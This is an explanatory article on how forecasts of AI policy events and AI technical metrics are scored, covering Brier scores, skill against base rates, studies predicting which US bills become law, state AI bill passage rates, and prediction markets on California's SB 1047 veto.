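# Forecasting AI policy events and AI technical metrics: which can be predicted, and how well

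## How forecasts are scored, and what it means for an outcome to be forecastable

A forecast states in advance how likely an event is, or what value a quantity will take, in a form that anyone can check later. Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either policy events or technical metrics. A policy event is a dated decision by a public body, such as a legislature enacting a law, a president issuing an order, or a standards organisation adopting a standard. A technical metric is a measured quantity about AI systems, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks) or a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

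Most questions about AI policy events are binary, meaning that the answer is yes or no. An example is "Will the US Congress enact a law that overrides state AI laws before the end of 2027?" Technical metrics mostly lead to continuous questions, which have a number as the answer, such as "What will be the highest score on a given mathematics benchmark at the end of 2027?" Some questions reverse this pattern by asking for the date on which Congress will act, or whether the benchmark score will pass 90%. Binary and continuous questions use different scoring formulas.

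Turning every metric question into a yes-or-no question would remove that difference but discard information. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, trained pairs of statistical models to predict strong wind and heavy rain in southeastern France. One model in each pair learned from the measured values, the other only from whether the weather had crossed a threshold. The models trained on measured values did better, and their advantage grew as crossings became rarer. Benchmark forecasters lose information in the same way if they learn only that a score fell short of 90%, and not whether it missed by one point or forty.

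### Tournaments, markets and surveys

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people, teams or algorithms answer the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The best-known one, Aggregative Contingent Estimation, was a four-year programme started in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The agency posed hundreds of geopolitical questions, and competitors updated their answers daily (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit the win of their own team, the Good Judgment Project, partly to its elite groups of "super forecasters". These were the top 2% of its volunteers each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. "Superforecaster"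 now means someone whom organisers have selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if an event happens. Observers read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. In an expert survey, a researcher asks specialists for their estimates, usually once and usually without any reward for accuracy. The specialists know the field, but few have a tested record as forecasters.

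### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

The standard measure for binary questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N questions, with p the forecast probability and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some older work, including the IARPA programme, adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Those scores need to be halved before they are compared with modern ones.

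Why square the gap? Suppose that the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The sum is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the logarithmic score as another strictly proper score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

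The rearranged formula also splits the score into two sources of error. The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error. Nobody can measure the two separately for real events, because history runs only once and q stays unknown. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by asking 24 language models about simulated worlds, including a city-building game. They replayed each world 1,000 times from the same starting point, treated the share of replays in which an event occurred as its true probability, and scored the models only on their avoidable error.

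Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Calibration is a useful check but a poor measure of insight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. The Brier score correctly ranks her first, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%.

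### Scoring forecasts of numbers and dates

For continuous questions the counterpart of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the outcome being x or less, and y the value that came about. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. A forecast of a quantity contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold x, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of them all. If the forecaster names a single number with certainty, the CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the outcome.

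The CRPS is therefore in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as percentage points or arithmetic operations, and cannot be compared directly with a Brier score. The forecasting platform Metaculus rescales each question's range of answers to run from 0 to 1, so that the CRPS becomes an average of Brier scores over all thresholds. The two scores then look comparable, but a forecaster who knows nothing gets a different score on each. Saying 50% on a binary question scores 0.25, while spreading the probability evenly over the range of a continuous question scored 0.172 on average on the AI questions that Metaculus analysed. Even forecasters with no knowledge of either metrics or policy should therefore be expected to get a lower score on metrics. The rescaled score also depends on the range the question writer chooses, because doubling the width of the range halves the score for the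 same forecast and outcome.

### Baselines and skill

A score is hard to interpret without a naive baseline to compare it with. A naive baseline is a simple rule that a forecaster with real insight ought to beat. For policy events, the obvious baseline is the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. The base rate usually depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. For example, "bills in Congress" and "bills with the support of the majority leader" produce very different rates. For technical metrics, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues".

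CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather-research centre, separates accuracy, the agreement between forecast and truth, from skill, the accuracy relative to such a reference. The skill score expresses the gain as a share:

skill score = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative value. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this measure is generally not proper, so a forecaster can sometimes improve her result by misstating her beliefs. When skill is calculated from Brier scores, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but not over a handful.

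How skilled a forecast looks then depends on the baseline it is compared with. Benchmark scores and training compute have mostly risen, so "no change" is easy to beat, but a rule that extends past growth can be very hard to beat. In a strategy game that Lee and colleagues also simulated, none of the 24 models beat a rule that took the current value and added the changes seen in other games. The rule's excess error was 0.070, and the best model's was 0.402. The rule had an advantage because the models saw only the early part of one game, before most of the growth.

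### Two senses of "forecastable"

People who call an outcome forecastable may mean either that the expected error is small or that a forecaster can beat a naive baseline. The error can be small even when the forecaster does no better than the baseline. If she always states the correct base rate p, her average Brier score is the unavoidable part, p(1 − p). *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) reports that roughly 4% of bills in the US Congress become law. For an event with that base rate, her score would be 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, compared with 0.25 for an event with an even chance.

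| How often the event happens | Brier score from always stating the base rate | Brier score needed for a skill of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 4% | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| 25% | 0.188 | 0.150 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 |

A forecaster can get an excellent-looking score of 0.038 without any insight into which events will happen, while a mediocre-looking 0.20 on even-chance questions requires real knowledge.

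Rescaling the Brier score does not remove the advantage of forecasting rare events. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They reported that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, or an index of 70.6%, on ForecastBench, a running test of AI systems as forecasters. Someone who always forecast 4% for events that happen 4% of the time would have an index of 80%.

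Averaging scores over questions with different base rates can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen, but has no insight into the even-chance questions, averages 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves her score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives her a lower, and therefore better, average of about 0.10.

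A model's error and skill can fall together. Baggio and Muzy give a mathematical example in which they add more and more noise to a predictable signal. As the noise grows, the true probability of the event on any given day moves closer to the long-run base rate. The model's estimate of that probability becomes more accurate but less useful for telling days with the event from days without it.

Poor accuracy does not always mean that the forecaster failed. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, argue that one should ask how predictable a series is at a given horizon (the time between a forecast and its outcome) and under a given measure of error. Their index is 1 minus the ratio of a short-range forecast's expected error to a long-range forecast's. For private investment spending in the United States, with ten-year forecasts as the long-range comparison, the index was almost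 80% at one quarter, 20% at one year and nearly zero beyond two years.

Failure to beat the baseline also doesn't prove that an outcome can't be forecast. In the city game, all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events that occurred in 1.5% of replays. None did better than a constant forecast of 5%, though Lee and colleagues could choose that figure only because they knew how rare the events were. Better estimates were possible, but the models didn't make them. For real events, the skill of the best forecaster so far is only a lower bound on what forecasters could achieve.

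### What a fair comparison holds equal

Gneiting and Raftery state that forecast scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Forecasts of laws and forecasts of benchmark scores never cover the same situations, so they have to be compared by their skill against a suitable baseline. Several conditions must also be alike for both.

The forecast horizon is an obvious influence on scores. Lee and colleagues found that the models' excess error on continuous questions in the city game rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. It did not rise on binary questions, because the mix of questions changed with the horizon and hid the effect. Many published scores also blend horizons, since Metaculus in its analysis and the IARPA programme both averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open. If a bill stalls halfway through that time,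 a forecaster who said 50% before it stalled and 2% afterwards gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, half the 0.25 that her opening forecast would have scored alone.

The questions should also have been about equally uncertain when the forecasters answered them. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) grades a question's difficulty by how undecided the consensus forecast was, not by the outcome, since that would introduce hindsight. ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from each score and adds back the average difficulty, using a formula set out in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). For many ForecastBench questions, that estimate depends on how well all the forecasting methods scored, so it is of little use for comparing platforms that have no forecasters in common.

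Pooling easy and hard questions under one baseline can misrepresent a forecaster's skill. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) warned meteorologists that a pooled score may show a different skill from the one expected if the event's frequency varies among the cases. For the 100 questions of Paleka and colleagues, the pooled base rate is 27.5%, which gives a baseline score of 0.199. A forecaster who knows only which questions belong to the group of rare events, and forecasts each group's base rate, scores 0.149. This is a skill of 0.25 relative to the baseline, with no insight into individual events.

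Selection is harder to correct for. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster's mean Brier score depends on which events she chose to forecast. It also depends on which questions the writers chose to ask. In a ForecastBench question set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict. Writers of policy questions tend to pick bills that are already in the news. The chances of those bills are surely better than the 4% rate for all bills, so that rate is the wrong baseline for them. Writers of metric questions tend to pick benchmarks on which AI systems have made substantial progress but which they have not yet solved, where scores can change the most.

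Finally, scores depend on the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is answered. A law may pass in a weakened form, or a developer may report a benchmark score under conditions that the question writer did not foresee. Paleka and colleagues note mistaken or controversial resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and an error rate of 1–5% in an earlier study that resolved questions automatically. Such errors distort scores most when events are rare. If 2% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster with perfect foresight still gets a Brier score of 0.02. That is more than half of the 0.038 that a forecaster would get by always predicting the base rate for events with a 4% chance.

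## Predicting whether a bill becomes law

A bill in the United States usually goes first to a committee of the chamber where a legislator introduced it. If the committee recommends it, the full chamber can vote on it, and the other chamber then repeats the process. The president, or the governor for a state bill, can sign or veto a bill that both chambers have passed. Each step leaves a dated public record, and Congress alone considers thousands of bills in every two-year term. Researchers can therefore test forecasts of whether bills become law on far more cases than forecasts of executive orders or technical standards.

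### Forecasts for every bill in Congress, 2001 to 2015

Nay tested his models on 68,863 bills, of which 2,513 became law. He forecast the bills of seven Congresses (two-year terms) in order, training the models only on earlier Congresses. After each round, he added that Congress to the training data and forecast the next. Like a real forecaster, the models therefore had the outcomes of past bills but not of the ones being forecast.

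The models used each bill's text and political context. Nay trained some small language models on bills that had become law and others on bills that had failed. He scored each sentence of a new bill with both kinds, combined the scores with the past rate of enactment to get a probability, and averaged the probabilities across the bill. The contextual variables included the share of seats held by the sponsor's party, the sponsor's length of service and committee posts, the number of co-sponsors, the subject, the length of the text and the month of introduction. Nay used three statistical methods to make forecasts from these inputs, and trained a further model to learn how much weight to give each method.

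Nay did all this twice, once with each bill's earliest version (almost always the text as introduced) and once with its most recent. His baseline was the share of bills from the same chamber that had become law in earlier Congresses.

Besides Brier scores, Nay reported the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen bill that became law than to a randomly chosen bill that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The skill scores below are calculated from his Brier scores. For example, the full model's skill at introduction is 1 − 0.029/0.035, or about 17%.

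| Information used | Brier score | Skill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.035 | 0% | 0.58 |
| Text, at introduction | 0.035 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Context, at introduction | 0.031 | 11% | 0.83 |
| Text and context, at introduction | 0.029 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Text, latest version | 0.027 | 23% | 0.93 |
| Context, latest version | 0.028 | 20% | 0.87 |
| Text and context, latest version | 0.021 | 40% | 0.96 |

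Nay rounded the Brier scores to three decimals, so the 17% improvement over the base rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 20%. That is a modest gain for a model that uses the bill's sponsor, committee and full text.

The same forecasts look better by AUC than by skill score, because AUC measures only how well they rank the bills. The text-only model at introduction ranked bills much better than chance, but its probabilities were no more accurate than the base rate. A model that used only the titles had an AUC of about 0.8 and a Brier score of 0.047, worse than the baseline's. It sometimes gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and was wrong.

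Among the contextual variables, having a sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's forecast substantially, particularly at introduction, and a sponsor's long service in Congress also raised it. Bills on taxation and foreign trade had the worst prospects. Nay warns that these are associations within his model, not causes. For instance, House bills became law more often than Senate bills (4.3% against 2.5%), but coming from the House lowered a bill's forecast once the model accounted for the other variables.

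### Why the latest text helps so much

Skill may have risen from 17% to 40% at least partly because the model picked up signs that a bill had a newer version, whatever the new text said. Congress rewrites few bills, mostly those that are advancing. For 87% of the bills in Nay's test, the latest text was still the original because the bill had gone no further.

As a rough calculation, suppose that all 2,513 bills that became law were among the 13% with a later version. About 28% of that group would then have become law. A forecaster who said 28% for every bill with a later version and 0% for all others would get a Brier score of 0.026, a skill of about 25% and an AUC of 0.95. This is the best that a forecaster could do with that fact alone, since some bills may have passed without a new version. It is still slightly better than Nay's text-only model, which used the latest version of every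 bill. His full model did better, at 0.021, so it must have used other information too, some of which was context already available at introduction.

Nay's analysis of the variables supports the objection. Longer bills had a lower predicted chance of enactment when the model used their original text, but a higher chance when it used their latest text, as one would expect if bills grow as they advance. Likewise, a text dated in the second year of a Congress raised the predicted chance only in the latest-version data. Nay suggests that such a date can indicate that someone is updating the bill.

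The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care reform, is an extreme case. It began as a short bill on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, and Senate leaders later used its bill number for a 906-page health-care law. The model's forecast rose from 23% with the original text to 60% with the latest, but the two texts contained very different policies.

Anyone forecasting a bill partway through the legislative process should take into account that a committee has rewritten it. But she cannot know whether the version she has is the last one, whereas Nay's data contained the last version of every bill. The 17% is therefore the better guide to forecasts made at introduction, and the 40% probably overstates how well the same model could do while bills were still under consideration.

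### Most bills die in committee

Most bills fail in committee. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) covers 51,762 bills introduced in the House of Representatives between 1993 and 2011. Only 13.2% survived committee, but nearly 90% of the bills that committees recommended passed the full House. Dividing Nay's 4.3% enactment rate for House bills by the 13.2% survival rate suggests that roughly a third of the bills that got out of committee became law. This estimate is crude because the two studies cover different years and some bills bypass committees. Even so, a committee's recommendation would raise a forecast from about 4% to about 33%, far more than most facts known at introduction could.

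Yano and colleagues trained their model on the Congresses up to January 2009 and tested it on the 6,571 House bills in the next Congress. Predicting that every bill would die in committee was wrong for 12.6% of them. Using information about the sponsor, the committee and the date reduced the error only to 11.8%, and adding the bills' text reduced it to 9.6%. The full model identified only 314 of the 828 bills that survived committee and wrongly predicted survival for another 120.

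One can compare this result with Nay's by treating each yes-or-no answer as a forecast of 100% or 0%. The Brier score then equals the error rate, 0.096, compared with 0.110 for always forecasting 12.6%. That is a skill of about 13%, close to the 17% for Nay's model at introduction. Yano's model might have shown more skill if the test had used its probabilities.

Party again mattered a lot. Bills with a majority-party sponsor survived about two to five times as often as other bills, depending on the Congress. The committee chair also seems to have had outsized influence. Yano and colleagues estimated how committee members would vote on a bill from their past votes on bills with similar wording. An estimate for the chair alone reduced the error to 10.8%, slightly better than an estimate for the whole committee.

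Some of the most predictive words were signs of minor legislation. "Designate" in a title predicted that a bill would survive, probably because the word appears in bills that name federal buildings. Words about tax law predicted that a bill would die. Yano and colleagues suggest that committees often move the contents of tax bills into larger bills, so the original bill dies but its provisions may still become law. They also think legislators introduce many bills only to take a public position, without expecting them to pass.

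Bundling makes forecasting questions harder to write because "Will this bill become law?" and "Will this provision become law?" can have different answers. The base rates above apply only to bills.

### State legislatures differ more than bills do

In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) of FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data, studied more than a million bills from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, meaning the full chamber where it was introduced would consider it. On average, 41% of a state's bills did, but the share was under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and 75% in Colorado and Arkansas.

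Because legislatures work so differently, Eidelman and colleagues built separate models for each chamber. Their baseline always predicted the more common outcome in that legislature and was right for 68% of bills on average. The best models, using only information from about the time of introduction, were right for 85.9%. The 18% gain that the paper reports is therefore in percentage points. Errors fell by more than half, from 32% of bills to about 14%.

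| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| More common outcome in the state | 68% |
| Title and short description only | 73% |
| Sponsors only | 76% |
| Committee and procedural details | 81% |
| These details and sponsors | 85% |
| All of the above | 86% |
| All of the above and later legislative actions | 94% |

The last row shows that the models made fewer than half as many errors when they were given data on amendments, committee votes and other steps after introduction. This confirms what Nay's results suggested about timing.

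These results are better than those for Congress, but they aren't directly comparable. Reaching the floor is easier than becoming law, and far more common. More importantly, Eidelman and colleagues divided the bills into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. A model could therefore learn from other bills in the same session, including later ones that a forecaster could not have seen. The results show that the outcomes follow strong patterns, but not how well the models would have predicted the next session.

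The importance of predictors also varied by state, so a rule of thumb learned in one legislature may be of little use in another. Having a sponsor in the majority party was the most important sponsor-related variable in Wisconsin, where parties are strong, but one of the least important in Texas. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked in the top five in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but below two hundredth in Pennsylvania and Minnesota.

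Accuracy can be misleading when few bills pass. In *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020), Babafemi and Akinfaderin reported that their best model was 81% accurate on Kenyan bills, with a Brier score of 0.15. Only 65 of their 460 bills became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been about 86% accurate. Always forecasting the base rate of 14% would have scored about 0.12, so the model's skill relative to that forecast was roughly −24%. One likely reason is that they added artificial examples of successful bills to the training data, which can make a model overestimate the chance of passage.

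### Language models as forecasters of AI bills

Large language models can read a bill and estimate its probability of passing without special training on past legislation. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 99 AI bills from several jurisdictions, of which 38 passed and 61 failed. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the model predicted correctly. Random guessing gives 0.50.

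A rule based only on whether a bill came from the US Congress scored 0.86, because so few federal bills pass. A language model given a summary of the bill scored 0.80, even though its prompt included the federal base rate. When Le and colleagues added a list of events that had preceded the bill, the score rose to 0.89. All of that gain came from the minority of bills for which they had such events. Once again, information about the legislature and about what had happened so far was more useful for prediction than the text.

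The highest score, 0.96, came from a version in which eight copies of a model exchanged responses before producing one final forecast. However, 64% of the bills in the test predate the models' training, so the training data may have included some of the outcomes. The 0.89 score also calls for caution, because many of the events came from analyses published after the date of the bill. Le and colleagues do not regard any of these results as a fully controlled test of forecasting.

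Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain that a language model's score on past cases reflects its ability to predict new ones only if its training data and the test data do not overlap. Leaving the outcome out of the prompt isn't enough, since it may appear in the training data. The safest approach is to test a model with a fixed training cutoff only on bills whose fate became known after that date. Nay's older method meets this standard because each of his models was trained only on data from earlier Congresses.

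Predicting legislators' votes accurately does not show that a model can predict which bills become law. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) describes language-model agents that play individual members of the House and predict their votes, with high accuracy on records from 2021 to 2024. But a bill that comes to a vote has usually survived committee already, and most bills at that stage pass, so the hard part of forecasting a new law is predicting which bills will reach a vote.

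### How often AI bills become law

Most AI bills in the United States are state bills. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 634 AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, a rate of 15.6%, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, a rate of 11.9%. A forecaster who knew the number of 2025 bills in advance and applied the 2024 rate would have predicted 189 laws.

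Other trackers agree fairly well on the number of laws. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 150 state laws, including only those whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159, according to its director in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

They differ much more on the number of bills. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *The State of State AI* (2025), tracked only 210 bills, of which 20 (9.5%) had passed the legislature or become law. It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and education, because it focused on new duties for private companies. Some of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision and could be vetoed, as California's SB 1047 was in 2024.

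Excluding criminal law makes a considerable difference. Of the 144 laws in MultiState's count, 67 covered deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), usually by banning particular uses. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of those were narrow. Most of the 144 are therefore poor precedents for forecasting whether a broad law on AI companies will pass.

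*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) identified 386 state AI bills in 2025 and found that passage rates varied widely by subject. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", a theme close to routine government work, 44 (38.6%) had passed by October. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills protecting individuals. About 80% of the transparency bills were still active, so their final rate could be higher.

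Denford and colleagues also looked for state traits that might explain the results, and found that AI bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states and less often in states with a strong business environment. These patterns are harder to use in a forecast because the researchers identified them after the fact from 2025 bills and did not test them on later ones.

Brennen counted 109 state AI laws passed in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29, which Brennen thinks may partly reflect federal pressure on states. The subjects also changed. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and 14 became law. Only California and New York had passed such laws the year before, so a forecaster relying on the 2025 record would have had very little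 evidence about how these bills would fare.

In Congress the rate is much lower. Le and colleagues searched the titles of all 82,967 bills introduced since 2015 and found 558 about AI, of which 14 (2.5%) had become law. Nay found a rate of 3.6% for all bills in an earlier period. The difference could easily be chance, because with only 14 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the AI rate runs from about 1.5% to 4.2%. Some of the 558 bills also belong to the current Congress and could still pass.

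Stanford HAI counts 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025. This is higher than the count based on titles, probably because a larger law with AI provisions can qualify whatever its title. Each law counts only once, however many AI provisions it has. Forecasting whether Congress will pass any AI provision therefore requires a different base rate from forecasting whether a particular AI bill will pass.

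### One bill, several base rates

Suppose a Colorado legislator introduces a bill requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. How likely it seems to become law depends heavily on which past bills one uses as the reference class.

| Reference class | Share that became law |
|---|---|
| State AI bills affecting private companies, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 9.5% |
| All state AI bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 11.9% |
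| State bills on companion chatbots, first half of 2026 (Brennen) | under 14% |
| State AI bills on transparency and trust, 2025 (Denford and colleagues) | 15.5% |
| All bills in Colorado, 2026 | 69.7% |

The Colorado figure comes from FiscalNote's *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026), which covers bills on every subject and also gives rates of 34.6% for California, 8.9% for New York and 1.1% for Minnesota. Some of these legislatures were still in session when van Erven collected the data in August, and the rates for states with two-year sessions are for bills introduced in 2025.

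The forecast changes by only a few percentage points depending on which rate for AI bills is used, but it rises from about one in eight to more than two in three if the rate for Colorado bills is used instead. Van Erven's data suggest that the state deserves more weight than the subject. In the 15 states that passed the most laws, the share of bills that became law ranged only from 20% to 36% across ten policy areas. Digital bills, which include AI bills, passed at a fairly ordinary rate by these figures, although Van Erven describes AI as a field in which bills are introduced years before laws follow. Digital bills made up just 2.1% of new laws, mainly because few were introduced.

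Across all the states, van Erven's figures add up to about 19,800 laws from 122,600 bills, or 16%, not far above the 12% for AI bills. Much of the difficulty of passing an AI bill therefore applies to any bill in legislatures such as New York's, where members introduce thousands that never become law.

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence by working with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds for state AI bills in 2025 were about 0.135, and those for all state bills about 0.193, so AI bills had roughly 0.7 times the usual odds. Multiplying each state's odds by 0.7 and converting back to a probability gives these starting points for the chatbot bill:

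| State | All bills | Adjusted for an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 69.7% | 62% |
| California | 34.6% | 27% |
| New York | 8.9% | 6% |
| Minnesota | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The adjustment assumes that AI bills are at the same disadvantage in every state, and that legislators introduce them in roughly the same states as other bills. Neither is likely to be exactly true. If AI bills are more common in states where most bills fail, the 0.7 overstates their disadvantage. But Colorado's high rate includes many routine bills, and a new duty on technology companies is bound to meet more opposition than most of those.

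Choosing the wrong reference class can make a forecast much less accurate. If the bill's true chance in Colorado is 62%, a forecaster who uses the national rate of 12% adds (0.62 − 0.12)², or 0.25, to her expected Brier score. In New York, the same 12% would add less than 0.004. After choosing a reference class, she can raise or lower her estimate based on the sponsor's party and whether the committee chair supports the bill. The committee's decision will usually change the estimate more than either of these.

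## State bills on frontier AI: what prediction markets said and what happened

Governors approve most of the bills that reach them. Between 2024 and 2026, four bills on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) reached a governor. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a weaker successor, SB 53, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 became law in 2026. Forecasters bet on the outcomes of the first three bills, or on closely related questions.

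### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, says it would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represents San Francisco. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after the sponsors took up its suggestions. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which gives the supporters' account, reports final votes of 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. It also cites a poll, with wording agreed by both sides, that found Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

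Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto SB 1047. Soon after the legislature passed the bill, the price on Polymarket, where people bet real money, reportedly implied about a 57% chance of enactment. By 20 September, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to Newsom letting the deadline pass, which would make the bill law without his signature. The last two add up to a 23% chance of enactment. Three other Manifold markets on the same outcome implied 23%, 25% and 26%.

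Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a question with 118 forecasters, ended with a 1% forecast for enactment. The question was open until 30 September, so forecasters could update after the veto, which makes the prices of 20 September much better evidence of foresight.

Mowshowitz notes that Newsom had given at least one public hint some weeks before the veto, when he warned that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on smaller developers. In his veto message, Newsom made nearly the opposite objection, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Mowshowitz doesn't believe the objection about covering only the largest models and suggests three other reasons for the veto: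 worry about the effect on industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. A forecaster who relied on Newsom's earlier warning would have expected an exemption for small developers to improve the bill's chances.

### Was Newsom's usual veto rate the right base rate?

People who thought the markets were too pessimistic could point to Newsom's record. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist and law teacher, publishes yearly counts of the governor's decisions. The figures below come from his *Overview of 2023 Bill Actions by Governor Newsom* (2023) and his Capitol Weekly column, *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*. The column puts the ten-year average veto rate at 15%.

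| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |

The rate was under 8% in 2021 but varied little in the other years. On this evidence, SB 1047 had about an 85% chance of becoming law.

The objection was that SB 1047 was nothing like the average bill. Most of the roughly one thousand bills that reach the governor each year get little public attention, but SB 1047 had divided the technology industry and drawn in national politicians. CalMatters' *New California laws 2024* lists bad policy, redundancy and cost as Newsom's typical reasons for a veto, but adds that he also blocks bills because they are controversial or opposed by powerful interests.

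The wide margins in the legislature were weak evidence that Newsom would sign SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021), 56 of the 66 bills he vetoed in 2021 had passed both houses by at least two-thirds, the margin needed to override him. SB 1047 fell short of that in the Assembly, where 49 of 80 members voted for it.

Going from a 15% chance of a veto to a 77% chance multiplies the odds by about 19, from roughly 0.18 to 3.3. To justify a 77% forecast, the features that set SB 1047 apart would therefore need to be about 19 times as common among the bills Newsom vetoes as among those he signs. A small number of bills could produce such a ratio. If 24 of the 1,206 bills of 2024 had drawn opposition of this kind, and Newsom had vetoed 19 of them, the ratio would be about 20. The figures 24 and 19 are invented, so settling the argument would have required counting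 past bills with comparable opponents and how many of them Newsom vetoed.

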